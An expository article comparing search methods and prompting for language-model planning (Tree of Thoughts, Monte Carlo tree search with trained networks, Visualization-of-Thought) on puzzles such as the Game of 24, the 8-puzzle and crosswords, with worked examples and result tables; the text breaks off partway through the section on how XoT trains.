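# Search Modules and Prompting for Planning with Language Models: Tree of Thoughts, Monte Carlo Tree Search and Visualization-of-Thought Compared

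## Planning puzzles and the jobs a solver must do

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of moves that leads from a starting state to a goal. A state is a complete description of the problem at one moment, such as the position of every tile on a sliding puzzle. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues began to describe problem solving as a search through such states, and programs that search this way have long solved small puzzles easily. Large language models, the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems, were first applied to these puzzles without built-in search. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right, and early models often went wrong within the first few words of a plan.

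Researchers have tried to help language models plan by adding an outside search program or by changing the prompt. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) uses a program that collects several suggested next steps, has the model rate them, and continues from the best. *Everything of Thoughts* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2023) uses a program that runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), guided by small networks trained on the puzzle. MCTS simulates many continuations and spends more effort on those that have done well or had little testing. *Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao et al., 2024) uses only a prompt, called Visualization-of-Thought (VoT), which instructs the model to draw the state in text after each reasoning step. All three groups reported gains over ordinary prompting, but mostly on different puzzles, and each method takes over a different part of the work.

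### Search trees and chains of thought

One small puzzle is to combine all three of the numbers 4, 4 and 10 into 24 using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each move replaces two of the numbers with the result of one operation. For example, 4 + 4 leaves 8 and 10, and 10 − 4 leaves 4 and 6. Ten different states are one move away from the start, and these are called its successors. Each two-number state has its own successors, which are single numbers, and the puzzle ends when one of them is 24. A search tree is a diagram with the start at the top and the successors below it, level by level. Only one of the ten branches in this tree contains a solution, which is 10 − 4 = 6 followed by 4 × 6 = 24.

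Breadth-first search works through the tree level by level, so it generates all ten two-number states before any state below them. The first solution it finds is one with the fewest moves, but it must store a whole level at a time, and levels grow quickly. Depth-first search follows one branch to the bottom and backtracks when the branch fails. If it begins with 4 + 4 = 8, it tries every result of combining 8 and 10 (18, 2, −2, 80, 0.8 and 1.25), finds no 24, returns to the start and takes the next branch. It needs little memory, but it can spend a long time in a part of a large tree that contains no solution.

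Neither method, in its plain form, estimates which branches are promising. A heuristic adds a quick estimate of how promising each unfinished state is, but even a plausible heuristic can rank states badly. Suppose it ranks them by the gap between 24 and the largest number left, smallest gap first. It then puts 16 and 10 first, with a gap of 8, and ranks 4 and 6, the only pair that can still make 24, seventh out of ten. A search that uses this ranking only to decide which states to explore first will find the solution late, while one that keeps only the top five states will discard 4 and 6 and never find it.

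The 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle on a 3-by-3 board, has a much better heuristic, Manhattan distance. It counts the rows and columns between each tile's current square and its goal square, then adds up the counts. Each move slides one tile by one square, so the total can fall by at most one per move and never exceeds the true number of moves remaining. Search algorithms can use such an estimate to guarantee a shortest solution. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, used Manhattan distance to compute the exact solution length of each of their test puzzles.

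Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by putting a few examples with worked steps in the prompt. Later versions often drop the examples and add "Let's think step by step." For the small puzzle above, a good chain would be "10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6; 4 × 6 = 24." With eight worked examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. However, the prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

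Wei and colleagues also checked whether the steps mattered. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, it did about as well as with no steps. The same happened when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. The improvement seems to come from writing out the content of the steps before the answer.

In the search tree, though, a chain of thought is a single path from top to bottom. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the four-number version of the puzzle and found that around 60% of its chains had already failed after the first equation. The method doesn't send the model back to try another branch.

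### The puzzles and their sizes

That four-number version is the Game of 24. Under the rules in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025), a player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must use each exactly once, though intermediate results may be fractions. Every solution takes three moves. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six results, because subtraction and division give different answers in the two orders. There are therefore at most 36 first moves, then 18, then 6, which makes 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete sequences. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) also count the start and the unfinished states in *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, for a total of at most 4,573 states.

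*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) treats a + b and b + a as separate moves, so for the same puzzle it gives 48, 24 and 8 choices for the three moves, or 9,216 sequences. Adding numbers to the puzzle changes the count far more than the counting convention does. For the six-number version in *ChainSearch* (2026), the bound on the number of states is over 5,400 times larger than for four numbers.

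The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, so each state allows two, three or four moves. There are 9! = 362,880 possible layouts, and sliding tiles can reach exactly half of them from any given start, so 181,440 are solvable. All of these can be solved in 31 moves or fewer, and roughly 94% in 26 or fewer. Ding and colleagues tested their method only on layouts solvable within nine moves, so their results provide little evidence about layouts that need more.

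The Pocket Cube is the 2-by-2-by-2 version of Rubik's Cube. Ding and colleagues allowed nine moves, which turn the upper, right or front face by a quarter turn in either direction or by a half turn. These moves leave in place the one corner that touches none of the three faces. The other seven corners can change places in 7! ways and twist in 3⁶ ways, which gives 3,674,160 states. The hardest states take 11 moves to solve, while the test cubes needed at most four.

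Ding and colleagues call both puzzles NP-complete, a term for the hardest problems in a large class whose answers are easy to check. The term applies to families of puzzles that can grow without limit, such as sliding puzzles on boards of any size, but not to a single 3-by-3 board, which an ordinary computer can map out completely.

Wu and colleagues built two tasks on text grids. In the navigation task, the model reads a map of up to 7 by 9 squares and gives directions from a house to an office. The map generator draws one path of two to seven straight stretches and fills all the remaining squares with obstacles. Because only one route is open, the model has hardly any alternatives to search, and the hard part is reading the map and keeping track of its position.

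The other task is polyomino tiling. Five tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares each, exactly fill a 5-by-4 rectangle. Two are straight, two are T-shaped and one is L-shaped. Two or three of them are hidden, and the solver must choose which of two rotated or reflected versions of a hidden piece belongs in the space. Random guessing is right half the time.

Blocksworld and Sokoban come from older research on automated planning. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) uses both, among ten standard domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one uncovered block at a time. If the stacks' positions on the table don't matter, three blocks can form 13 arrangements and ten blocks about 59 million. The number of moves available at each step stays modest, though. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles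 with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that K stacks allow at most K(K − 1). In Sokoban, a worker in a walled warehouse must push boxes onto marked squares. The worker can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. The size of a Sokoban puzzle depends on the warehouse.

How hard these puzzles are for a language model depends on more than their size. The Game of 24 takes only three moves but offers dozens of choices, and a bad first move can make the puzzle unsolvable because it uses up two of the numbers. The 8-puzzle offers few choices at each move but can take many moves to solve. A solver can undo any mistake by sliding the tile back, and can also undo mistakes on the Pocket Cube and in Blocksworld. Sokoban also has long solutions, but some mistakes in it are permanent. Conventional software solves the smaller puzzles easily, and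 the search programs that Katz and colleagues tested needed about five milliseconds or less for an average Game of 24. Researchers use such puzzles because a program can check every step of an answer, which lets them see where a model went wrong.

### Five jobs

Any solver must propose moves, update the state of the board after each move, evaluate unfinished states, choose which state to explore next, and test whether it has reached the goal.

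Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, divides the work in nearly the same way, but into four parts, with no separate part for updating the state. In principle, as Sharon says, the text of the moves so far already implies the layout of the puzzle, but a model can still get the layout wrong. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) prints a Game of 24 prompt in which the model must propose a move and list the remaining numbers. In three of the ten worked examples shown, the move is legal but the list leaves out the number just made. For example, starting from 4, 4, 6 and 8, the list after 4 × 6 = 24 contains only 4 and 8.

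Such errors matter more as plans get longer. If a model updates the state correctly on 98% of moves, and its errors are independent, the chance that it still has the right state is 94% after three moves and about 53% after 31.

A solver must also choose good moves, even when the state is updated correctly. Schepanowski and Ling tested four models, including GPT-5-Thinking, on the 8-puzzle, applying each move for them and supplying the current board with a list of legal moves. The models still had to choose which move to make, and they chose so badly that none solved a single puzzle within the 50 moves allowed.

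The table shows which component does each job under four approaches. "Model" means the language model, "network" means a small network trained on the particular puzzle, and "program" means ordinary code. The Tree of Thoughts column describes the version for Game of 24, and the MCTS column describes Ding and colleagues' system.

| Job | Plain or chain-of-thought prompting | Tree of Thoughts | MCTS with trained networks | Visualization-of-Thought |
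|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose moves | Model | Model | Network, choosing among legal moves | Model |
| Update the state | Model | Model | Program | Model, by drawing it |
| Judge unfinished states | Model, with no separate step | Model, in a separate call | Network | Model, with no separate step |
| Decide what to explore next | Nobody: there is one path | Program | Program | Nobody: there is one path |
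| Test for the goal | Model | Program, after the last move | Program | Model |

The fourth row defines "external search". In Tree of Thoughts and MCTS, a program outside the language model stores the tree and picks the state to work on next. Sharon describes the model in such a system as a component without memory, which the program gives a state and which returns suggested moves or a rating. Engineers call this kind of code a harness, a broader term that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use in *Agentic Large Language Models* for code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. External search needs a harness, but many harnesses only pass messages to tools and search nothing.

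The amount of work the language model does in an external search varies widely. In Tree of Thoughts, it proposes, updates and judges, so its mistakes in any of those jobs directly affect the tree. In the system of Ding and colleagues, it does none of the five jobs during the search. Afterwards, it reads the finished path, points out errors for the search to repair, and writes the answer. Other versions of MCTS use no trained networks and have the language model propose and judge instead.

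Visualization-of-Thought differs from plain prompting in only one cell of the table. The model draws the current state before each new step, so it can read the layout from the drawing instead of reconstructing it from a list of moves. A clear drawing may well lead to better moves, but the model still writes one continuous answer along one path, and no program compares alternatives or goes back. Wu and colleagues even saw GPT-4 reconsider a wrongly rejected tile, which is a kind of backtracking, but the prompt does not ask for this and nothing ensures that it happens. Because drawing and search fill different rows of the table, a designer could combine them by asking for a drawing in every call that Tree of Thoughts makes.

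## Tree of Thoughts: breadth-first and depth-first search with the model as judge

To apply the Tree of Thoughts (ToT) framework to a new puzzle, a designer must choose how large a thought is, how the model produces candidate thoughts, how it judges the states they lead to, and which search algorithm uses those judgments. Yao and colleagues write a state as [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], where x is the problem and z₁ to zᵢ are the thoughts so far. The method needs no extra training because the model generates thoughts and judges states in response to ordinary prompts.

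### Four design choices

A thought should be small enough for the model to write several good and varied ones, but large enough for the model to judge whether it helps. A whole book is too long to write coherently in one go, and a single token is usually too short to judge. Yao and colleagues chose one equation for the Game of 24, one answer word for crosswords, and a short plan for a creative-writing task. This choice also determines the depth of the tree, which is always three equations for the Game of 24 and up to ten words for a 5-by-5 crossword, five across and five down.

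The program can collect candidates by sampling, which means sending the same prompt several times and relying on the randomness in the model's output, or by proposing, which means sending one prompt that asks for a list. Yao and colleagues recommend sampling for long thoughts such as paragraphs, because independent samples will differ. Samples of something as short as an equation would often repeat one another. A list avoids this because the model writes each item with the earlier ones in its context.

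Later work found weaknesses in both options. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), sampled branches often converge on similar content, which defeats the purpose of branching. Sharon warns that chat models tend to fill a list with a few likely ideas, so a list can end up less varied than separate samples. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) also point out in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* that the probability the model assigns to a sampled thought can serve as its score without extra computation. In a list, each item's probability depends on the items before it, so these probabilities are not comparable.

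The model can judge states by valuing them one at a time or by voting among them. A value prompt gives the model a single state, and the model returns a number, say from 1 to 10, or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". For the Game of 24, the model tries a few quick combinations (5, 5 and 14 add up to 24) and applies common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small). A vote prompt gives the model several states together, and the model picks the most promising. Voting suits tasks such as writing, where comparing two plans is easier than scoring either one. However, Sharon notes that a vote only ranks the states in that comparison, so the program can't use it to compare states from different parts of the tree. With either method, the program can repeat the prompt several times and combine the answers, which takes more computation but smooths out random errors.

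The last choice is the search algorithm. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for the Game of 24 and creative writing, and depth-first search for crosswords. In plain pseudocode, with T for the number of steps and b for the breadth, the breadth-first version is:

```
kept = [the problem]
repeat T times:
    candidates = []
    for each state in kept:
        ask the model for next thoughts
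        for each thought:
            add (state + thought) to candidates
    ask the model to rate every candidate
    kept = the b candidates with the highest ratings
ask the model for a final answer from the best state in kept
```

Sharon classifies this version as beam search, a level-by-level search of fixed width, because it keeps only b states on each level. The number of kept states grows only in proportion to the depth of the tree, but the program can never return to a state it has dropped.

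### A Game of 24 by hand

In this example, the program sends the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 to the model with a prompt that contains one worked example. The model replies with a list of possible equations and the numbers left after each one. The program then asks the model to label each candidate three times and converts the labels to numbers so it can add them up. Sharon gives 2 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible" as example values. The labels below are invented, and b is 3 to keep the example short.

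| First move | Numbers left | Three labels | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 | keep |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 | keep |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | keep |
| 4 + 13 = 17 | 9, 10, 17 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 | drop |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 | drop |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | drop |

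The judge made one mistake here, because 3, 4 and 9 can still make 24 (9 − 3 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24). The mistake does no harm because all three kept states are also solvable. For these four numbers, 7 of the 36 possible first moves can still lead to 24, so a program that keeps several states has a fair chance of keeping a solvable one.

The program now prompts the model for next moves from each kept state. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. The first should be rated "sure" and the second "impossible". The state 6, 9, 13 also leads to 4 and 6, through 13 − 9 = 4, as does the state 4, 13, 19, through 19 − 13 = 6. The three highest-rated candidates on this level therefore all contain the same pair of numbers. On the last level, the model proposes 4 × 6 = 24. It then combines the equations of the best path into (13 −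 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and a program checks the answer.

The numbers assigned to the labels can change which state ranks higher. If "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" count as 2, 1 and 0, a state with one "sure" and two "impossible" labels scores 2 and ranks below a state with three "maybe" labels, which scores 3. A designer who finds that the model's "sure" labels are nearly always right should give them more weight.

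### Results on the Game of 24 and their cost

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles from a website that sorts them by human solving time, and tested GPT-4 on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. They ran the experiments in May 2023 with b set to 1 or 5. The table shows the share of puzzles solved and, where the appendix lists them, the generated tokens and cost per puzzle.

| Method | Solved | Generated tokens | Cost |
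|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | not listed | not listed |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | not listed | not listed |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% | not listed | not listed |
| Direct answer with up to ten corrections | 27% | not listed | not listed |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 1 | 45% | not listed | not listed |
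| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

With b = 1 the program follows a single path and can't go back, as in a chain of thought. The rise from 4% to 45% must therefore come from comparing several candidates at each step before committing to one. Keeping five states adds another 29 points, because the program can then rate some states wrongly and still find a solution.

The fairest comparison for ToT is with the best of 100 chains, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 answers is right. This method is practical for the Game of 24 because a few lines of code can pick out a right answer, which isn't possible in many other tasks. ToT solved about 50% more puzzles and generated slightly less text, but cost about 57% more.

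The listed token counts do not fully explain ToT's stated price of 74 cents. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens and 6 cents per thousand generated tokens. At those rates, the 100 chains, with 2,200 prompt tokens, come to the stated 47 cents. ToT's entry gives 1,400 prompt tokens, which would make its total only 37 cents. A count of 14,000 would make it 75 cents, so the entry is probably a misprint. A large count is also expected because the program must send instructions and the current state with every call.

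One chain takes about 67 generated tokens, so the tree generates roughly 80 times as much text as a single attempt. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase in running cost at about 100 times. Yao and colleagues give a range of 5 to 100 times the generated tokens, depending on the task and settings. They suggest that the program could save tokens by stopping as soon as it finds a solution, or by keeping fewer than b states when the rest look impossible. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) describes a different search rule that, taking the better of two runs, solved 81% of Game of 24 puzzles with an average of 15,300 tokens, still fewer than ToT used in the same comparison.

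ToT works much less well with a weaker model. GPT-3.5 solved 19% of the puzzles with ToT, against 3% with a chain of thought, and Yao and colleagues had to put three worked examples in its proposal prompt instead of one. When GPT-4 proposed moves and GPT-3.5 judged states, the success rate was 64%. With the roles reversed, it was 31%. Replacing GPT-4 as the judge therefore lowered the success rate by 10 points, while replacing it as the proposer lowered it by 43, so proposing good moves is the harder job in this puzzle. A very small model may often fail to propose even valid moves. Pendurkar and Sharon left the Game of 24 out of their experiments because more than 40% of the moves from a Llama model with one billion parameters were invalid.

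Other models of the period performed as expected. Mo and Xin (2023), in *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models*, reran the method with the open model LLaMA-2-70B and solved 37% at b = 1 and 56% at b = 5, against 3% with a chain of thought. *MDToC* (2025) reports 56% for GPT-4o-mini and 88% for GPT-4o, which reached only 9% with a chain of thought. The same study also tested a somewhat different tree method with an added step that finds and repairs faulty equations. This raised GPT-4o-mini to 75% but improved GPT-4o by only two points. All these models predate the spread of models trained to reason at length before answering, so the gap between chain and tree applies to that earlier generation.

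### Depth-first search on crosswords

The crossword task is deeper and less regular. Each puzzle has ten clues, and the program fills in one word at a time. The search is depth-first, but the judge can end a path early:

```
search(state, step):
    if step > T:
        record the output and return
    for each next thought from the model, most promising first:
        new = state + thought
        if the model's rating of new is above the threshold:
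            search(new, step + 1)
    return to the parent state
```

The last line is the backtracking. The threshold does the pruning, because the program never explores anything below a state that fails it.

At each state, the program turns the words already on the board into letter patterns for the remaining clues. It asks the model five times which word to fill in next and how confident it is, then merges the answers into one ranked list. A new word may not change letters already on the board. After each word, the model checks every remaining clue, and the program abandons the state if the model labels any of them "impossible". For example, if TASKS fills the first row and MOTOR the second, the first column begins with TM. Its clue is "To heap", and no English word fits, so the program should remove the last word and try another. The program stops after 100 steps and outputs the deepest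 state it has explored, or the first one it reached if several are equally deep.

Yao and colleagues tested 20 puzzles with GPT-4, first with the full method and then with parts of it removed:

| Version | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts, full | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
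| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Full, with the best explored state as output | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

Removing backtracking lowered performance the most, bringing the share of correct words almost down to that of a chain of thought. This version could overwrite earlier words, but it had at most 20 steps, compared with 100 for the full version, so part of the loss may reflect fewer attempts. The sample is also small, and solving 20% of the puzzles rather than 5% means solving four rather than one.

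The last row shows that the program reached complete solutions to seven puzzles but output only four, because it outputs the deepest state, which is not always the best one.

Pruning helped on average, but it also discarded correct work. Small crosswords use rare and obsolete words, and GPT-4 sometimes labelled a correct word impossible. For example, it took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the program found complete solutions to four puzzles, three of which the full version could not solve within 100 steps, though it output only one of the four solutions. Pruning therefore saves steps on hopeless branches but makes some puzzles unsolvable when the judge rejects a correct word. Yao and colleagues suggest looking words up in a dictionary, which would remove many of these errors. They also note that specialised crossword programs already solve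 such puzzles, and that their aim was to test how far a general model could get by itself.

### Where the search added little

Yao and colleagues also tried a generic version of Tree of Thoughts on 100 questions from each of two common question sets. The model wrote five strategies and voted for the best, then wrote five solutions based on it and voted again. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the score rose from 86 with a chain of thought to 90. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, it rose from 82 to 83. With only 100 questions per set, both differences could easily be chance. A chain of thought already solved most of the mathematics problems, which left little to gain. Yao and colleagues suggest that on StrategyQA the model mainly lacked facts, which a search over its own thoughts can't supply.

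Creative writing lies between these tasks and the puzzles. The model received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. GPT-4 rated the passages for coherence on a scale of 1 to 10 and gave ToT an average of 7.56, against 6.93 for a chain of thought. Some of the authors also compared 100 pairs without knowing which method had produced which passage. They preferred ToT in 41 pairs and the chain of thought in 21, and found the rest about equal. However, the model scored slightly higher, at 7.67, without a tree search when it wrote a passage directly and then revised it up to five times.

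These results fit the broader pattern in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The survey concludes that tree search works best where the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming, that it adds little to open-ended writing or easy problems, and that it can make results worse when the judge's ratings are only weakly related to correctness.

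### Tree of Thoughts as classical search

In classical search terms, the model's proposals are a successor function and its ratings are a heuristic. Sharon uses this mapping to show which guarantees the method loses. The A* algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, ranks states by f = g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. A* guarantees a lowest-cost solution only if h, like Manhattan distance, never exceeds the true remaining cost.

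A ToT rating, by contrast, estimates the chance of success, so higher is better and adding it to g makes no sense. Taking the negative logarithm turns the chance into a cost, so 1 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes about 0.69. But this does not restore the guarantee, because the model can still rate a good state too low.

Even a search with no pruning could miss a solution, because a language model may propose a move in one call and leave it out of the next. Proofs that a classical search will find a solution usually assume that a state always has the same successors.

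Sharon compared 12 designs from earlier work and found that search order correlated with the depth of the task. For tasks with short solutions, such as the Game of 24, designers keep several alternatives and rank them against one another before going deeper. For longer tasks, such as crosswords and programming, they usually use depth-first search or MCTS to follow one path to its end before comparing it with others. Sharon notes that the sample is small and that the correlation does not prove that either order causes better results.

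Breadth-first search still suits a tree with only three levels. Ranking whole levels is feasible, and keeping several candidates helps because a bad first equation cannot be corrected later. In a deep tree, ranking every level takes more computation, and early ratings give less information about the final result. Depth-first search then reaches complete answers sooner, but it depends on a judge that can detect dead ends early.

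Best-first search is a third option. The program keeps all unexplored states in one queue and always takes the most promising, wherever it is in the tree. It can therefore return to a state that ranked sixth on its level, which the breadth-first version of ToT would have dropped. Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, compared the two methods with GPT-4o on Countdown, a number game like the Game of 24 but with a varying target. With three numbers, ToT solved 82% of the games and best-first search solved all of them. With five numbers, they solved 9% and 49%, and with seven, 0% and 11%.

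The paper attributes ToT's losses to its lack of backtracking. Best-first search probably also won partly because it could continue until it ran out of tokens, while ToT stopped after its last level. On a combined measure of wins per token, ToT scored higher than best-first search, 3.68 to 2.67. It also solved more 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, 54% to 41%. Best-first search thus makes sense when a puzzle offers many choices, the token budget is large and a dropped state may turn out to be the right one.

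Best-first search usually needs a rating for every state, which requires extra calls to the model. Pendurkar and Sharon avoid these calls with Levin tree search, which divides each state's depth by the probability the model assigns to the path leading there, and explores the state with the lowest value first. Suppose the model gives two first thoughts probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Their values are 1/0.51 = 1.96 and 1/0.49 = 2.04, so the program explores the first. If that thought has two equally likely continuations, each has a value of 2/(0.51 × 0.5) = 7.84, so the program explores the second thought before going deeper. Depth-first search would explore everything below the first thought before trying the second, even though their probabilities differ by only two percentage points.

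In these experiments, both searches stopped at the first complete answer, right or wrong. On Blocksworld problems that need four moves, a Llama model with eight billion parameters solved 28.6% with Levin tree search and 19.0% with depth-first search. At twelve moves, the figures were 6.5% and zero. Beam search did about as well on two-move problems but used too much of the budget on longer ones. Stopping at the first answer puts depth-first search at a disadvantage because it can't backtrack from a complete but wrong plan. A program with an exact test for the goal could reject the plan and backtrack, but many tasks have no such test.

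Most implementations also leave out tools that classical search has used for decades, such as duplicate detection, in which the program recognises a state it has already reached by another route. In the worked example above, the pair 4 and 6 filled all three places, and merging the copies would have freed two places for other states. For the Game of 24 this takes little code, because the program can sort the remaining numbers and compare the lists.

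Duplicates are even more common on puzzles with reversible moves. Ding and colleagues also ran ToT on the 8-puzzle and the Pocket Cube, where a program without this check can waste computation undoing and repeating moves. On the cube, 27 of the 81 possible two-move sequences turn the same face twice, so they end in a state reachable in at most one move.

Duplicates are harder to recognise when thoughts are written as free text, and Sharon lists this as an open problem. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) converts each new state into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then merges states whose numbers are close. *Chopping Trees* (2025) also merges similar branches while the tree grows, without training a model for each task. Both rely on similarity, which is risky in arithmetic because two lines that differ in a single digit can look almost the same but lead to different answers.

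Symmetry breaking removes states that are different but equivalent. Of the seven good first moves for 4, 9, 10 and 13, three repeat another move with the subtraction reversed. For instance, 9 − 13 = −4 leads to the same solution as 13 − 9 = 4 with two signs reversed, so exploring both is redundant.

The 12 designs in Sharon's comparison also lack heuristics computed from the rules of the puzzle, such as Manhattan distance for the 8-puzzle. With such a heuristic, a designer could use weighted A*, which multiplies the heuristic's estimate by a factor greater than 1. Weighted A* usually finds a solution sooner than ordinary A*, and the factor limits how much longer that solution can be than the shortest one. This limit would be useful for the sliding puzzles but not for the Game of 24, where every solution has three moves.

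Lazy evaluation, which puts off an expensive judgment until the search needs the result, would save money in any of these puzzles. The breadth-first version of ToT rates every candidate on a level, even when the first five are all certain to lead to 24. A lazy version could stop rating once it had b candidates labelled "sure". On the last level of the Game of 24, where each state is a single number, it could skip the model and compare that number with 24.

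## Monte Carlo tree search, with trained networks and without

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), unlike the breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts, keeps every move it has found and updates its estimate of a move each time it explores the moves that follow. One bad rating therefore delays finding a solution but doesn't prevent it, provided the search runs long enough.

The search needs a way to produce the next state and a way to judge states. *Everything of Thoughts* (XoT) uses code for the first and a small trained network for the second, while other systems use the language model for one or both. This choice largely determines what the systems cost to run and where they fail.

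### One simulation, step by step

For each move a from each state s, the program stores N(s, a), the number of times it has tried the move, and Q(s, a), the average result so far. Versions with a trained network also store P(s, a), the probability that the network gave the move before any search. The program then runs many short simulations. Each has four phases, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists in this order:

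1. Selection: starting from the current state, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that state to the tree, along with its possible moves.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how good the new state is.
4. Backpropagation: it carries the estimate back up the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on the path, and works the estimate into each move's average.

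The original form of MCTS evaluates a state by playing on to the end, often with random moves, hence the name "Monte Carlo". A value network makes this playout unnecessary. *Polygames* (2020) explains that, in game-playing programs, the network steers the search towards likely moves and cuts each simulation short.

After a set number of simulations, the program makes the move it has tried most often and searches again from the resulting state. Visit counts are more reliable than averages, because a move tried only once may have a high average due to one lucky estimate.

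### The selection rule

The score in the selection phase has to balance moves that have done well against moves the program has hardly tried. Ding and colleagues give the first rule below. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, uses the second, which *Solving NP-Hard Problems on Graphs with Extended AlphaGo Zero* (2019) restates.

```
XoT, as printed:  Q(s,a) + w · P(s,a) · √( N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) )
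AlphaGo Zero:     Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))
```

N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and the constants w and c set how much the program explores. The square root covers the whole fraction in XoT's rule but only the numerator in AlphaGo Zero's.

Suppose both constants are 1 and the program has visited a state 20 times. It has tried move A 12 times with good results and move B only 3 times with weaker results, although the network favours B. The other five visits went to other moves.

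| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result, Q | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Network's probability, P | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Visits, N(s, a) | 12 | 3 |
| Score under XoT's printed rule | 0.75 | 1.64 |
| Score under AlphaGo Zero's rule | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Under XoT's rule, A scores 0.5 + 0.2 × √(20/13) = 0.75 and B scores 0.3 + 0.6 × √(20/4) = 1.64, so the program tries B. Suppose the simulation ends in a state to which the network assigns a value of −0.5. B's average then falls to (3 × 0.3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.1 and its visit count rises to 4. B's new score is 1.33, so the program will try B again despite the bad result.

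Both rules choose B here, but they diverge as the visits add up. AlphaGo Zero's bonus shrinks towards zero in a long search, so the averages come to determine the choice. XoT's printed bonus does not shrink, because it depends almost entirely on a move's share of the visits. If A and B were the only moves and their averages stayed at 0.5 and 0.3, A would receive about 160 of 200 visits under AlphaGo Zero's rule and fewer than 40 under XoT's, so the program would play A under the first rule and B under the second. This is an extreme case, since real averages change during a search, but it shows that a network that favours the wrong move can do more damage under XoT's printed rule.

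XoT's version may be deliberate, since *Polygames* also puts the square root over the whole fraction. It is unclear from the XoT paper which rule the code used.

The formula for training the network also differs from AlphaGo Zero's, and here the printed version must contain an error. The network should learn to predict two things: the final result, and the share of visits that the search gave each move. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

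```
XoT, as printed:  (v − v̂)² + ε · log P
AlphaGo Zero:     (z − v̂)² − π · log P + c‖θ‖²
```

The first term compares the actual result (v or z) with the predicted one, v̂. The second compares the search's visit shares (ε or π) with the network's probabilities, P. The last term, absent from XoT's formula, penalizes large network weights.

If the search gave two moves 80% and 20% of the visits, ε · log P is −0.50 for a network that predicts exactly these shares and −1.33 for one that predicts 20% and 80%. With a plus sign, the wrong network has the smaller loss, so training would push the network away from the moves that the search visited most. A minus sign changes the losses to 0.50 and 1.33, which gives the right network the smaller loss. Ding and colleagues describe the aim as bringing the two sets of probabilities together, which requires the minus sign.

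MCTS programs can also merge duplicate states, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, implementations in the style of MuZero, a later DeepMind program, usually keep a plain tree. A plain tree simplifies backpropagation and keeps the visit counts consistent, but the search repeats work on duplicate states.

### How XoT trains and searches

A designer must define the states, moves and rewards for each new puzzle. Ding and colleagues used these settings:

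| | Game of 24 | 8-puzzle | Pocket Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The one to four numbers left | The layout of the tiles | The colours on each face |
| Move | Two numbers and an operation | One slide of the gap | One of nine turns |
| Reward | 1 for reaching 24, otherwise −1 | Minus the fewest moves still needed | Minus the fewest moves still needed |
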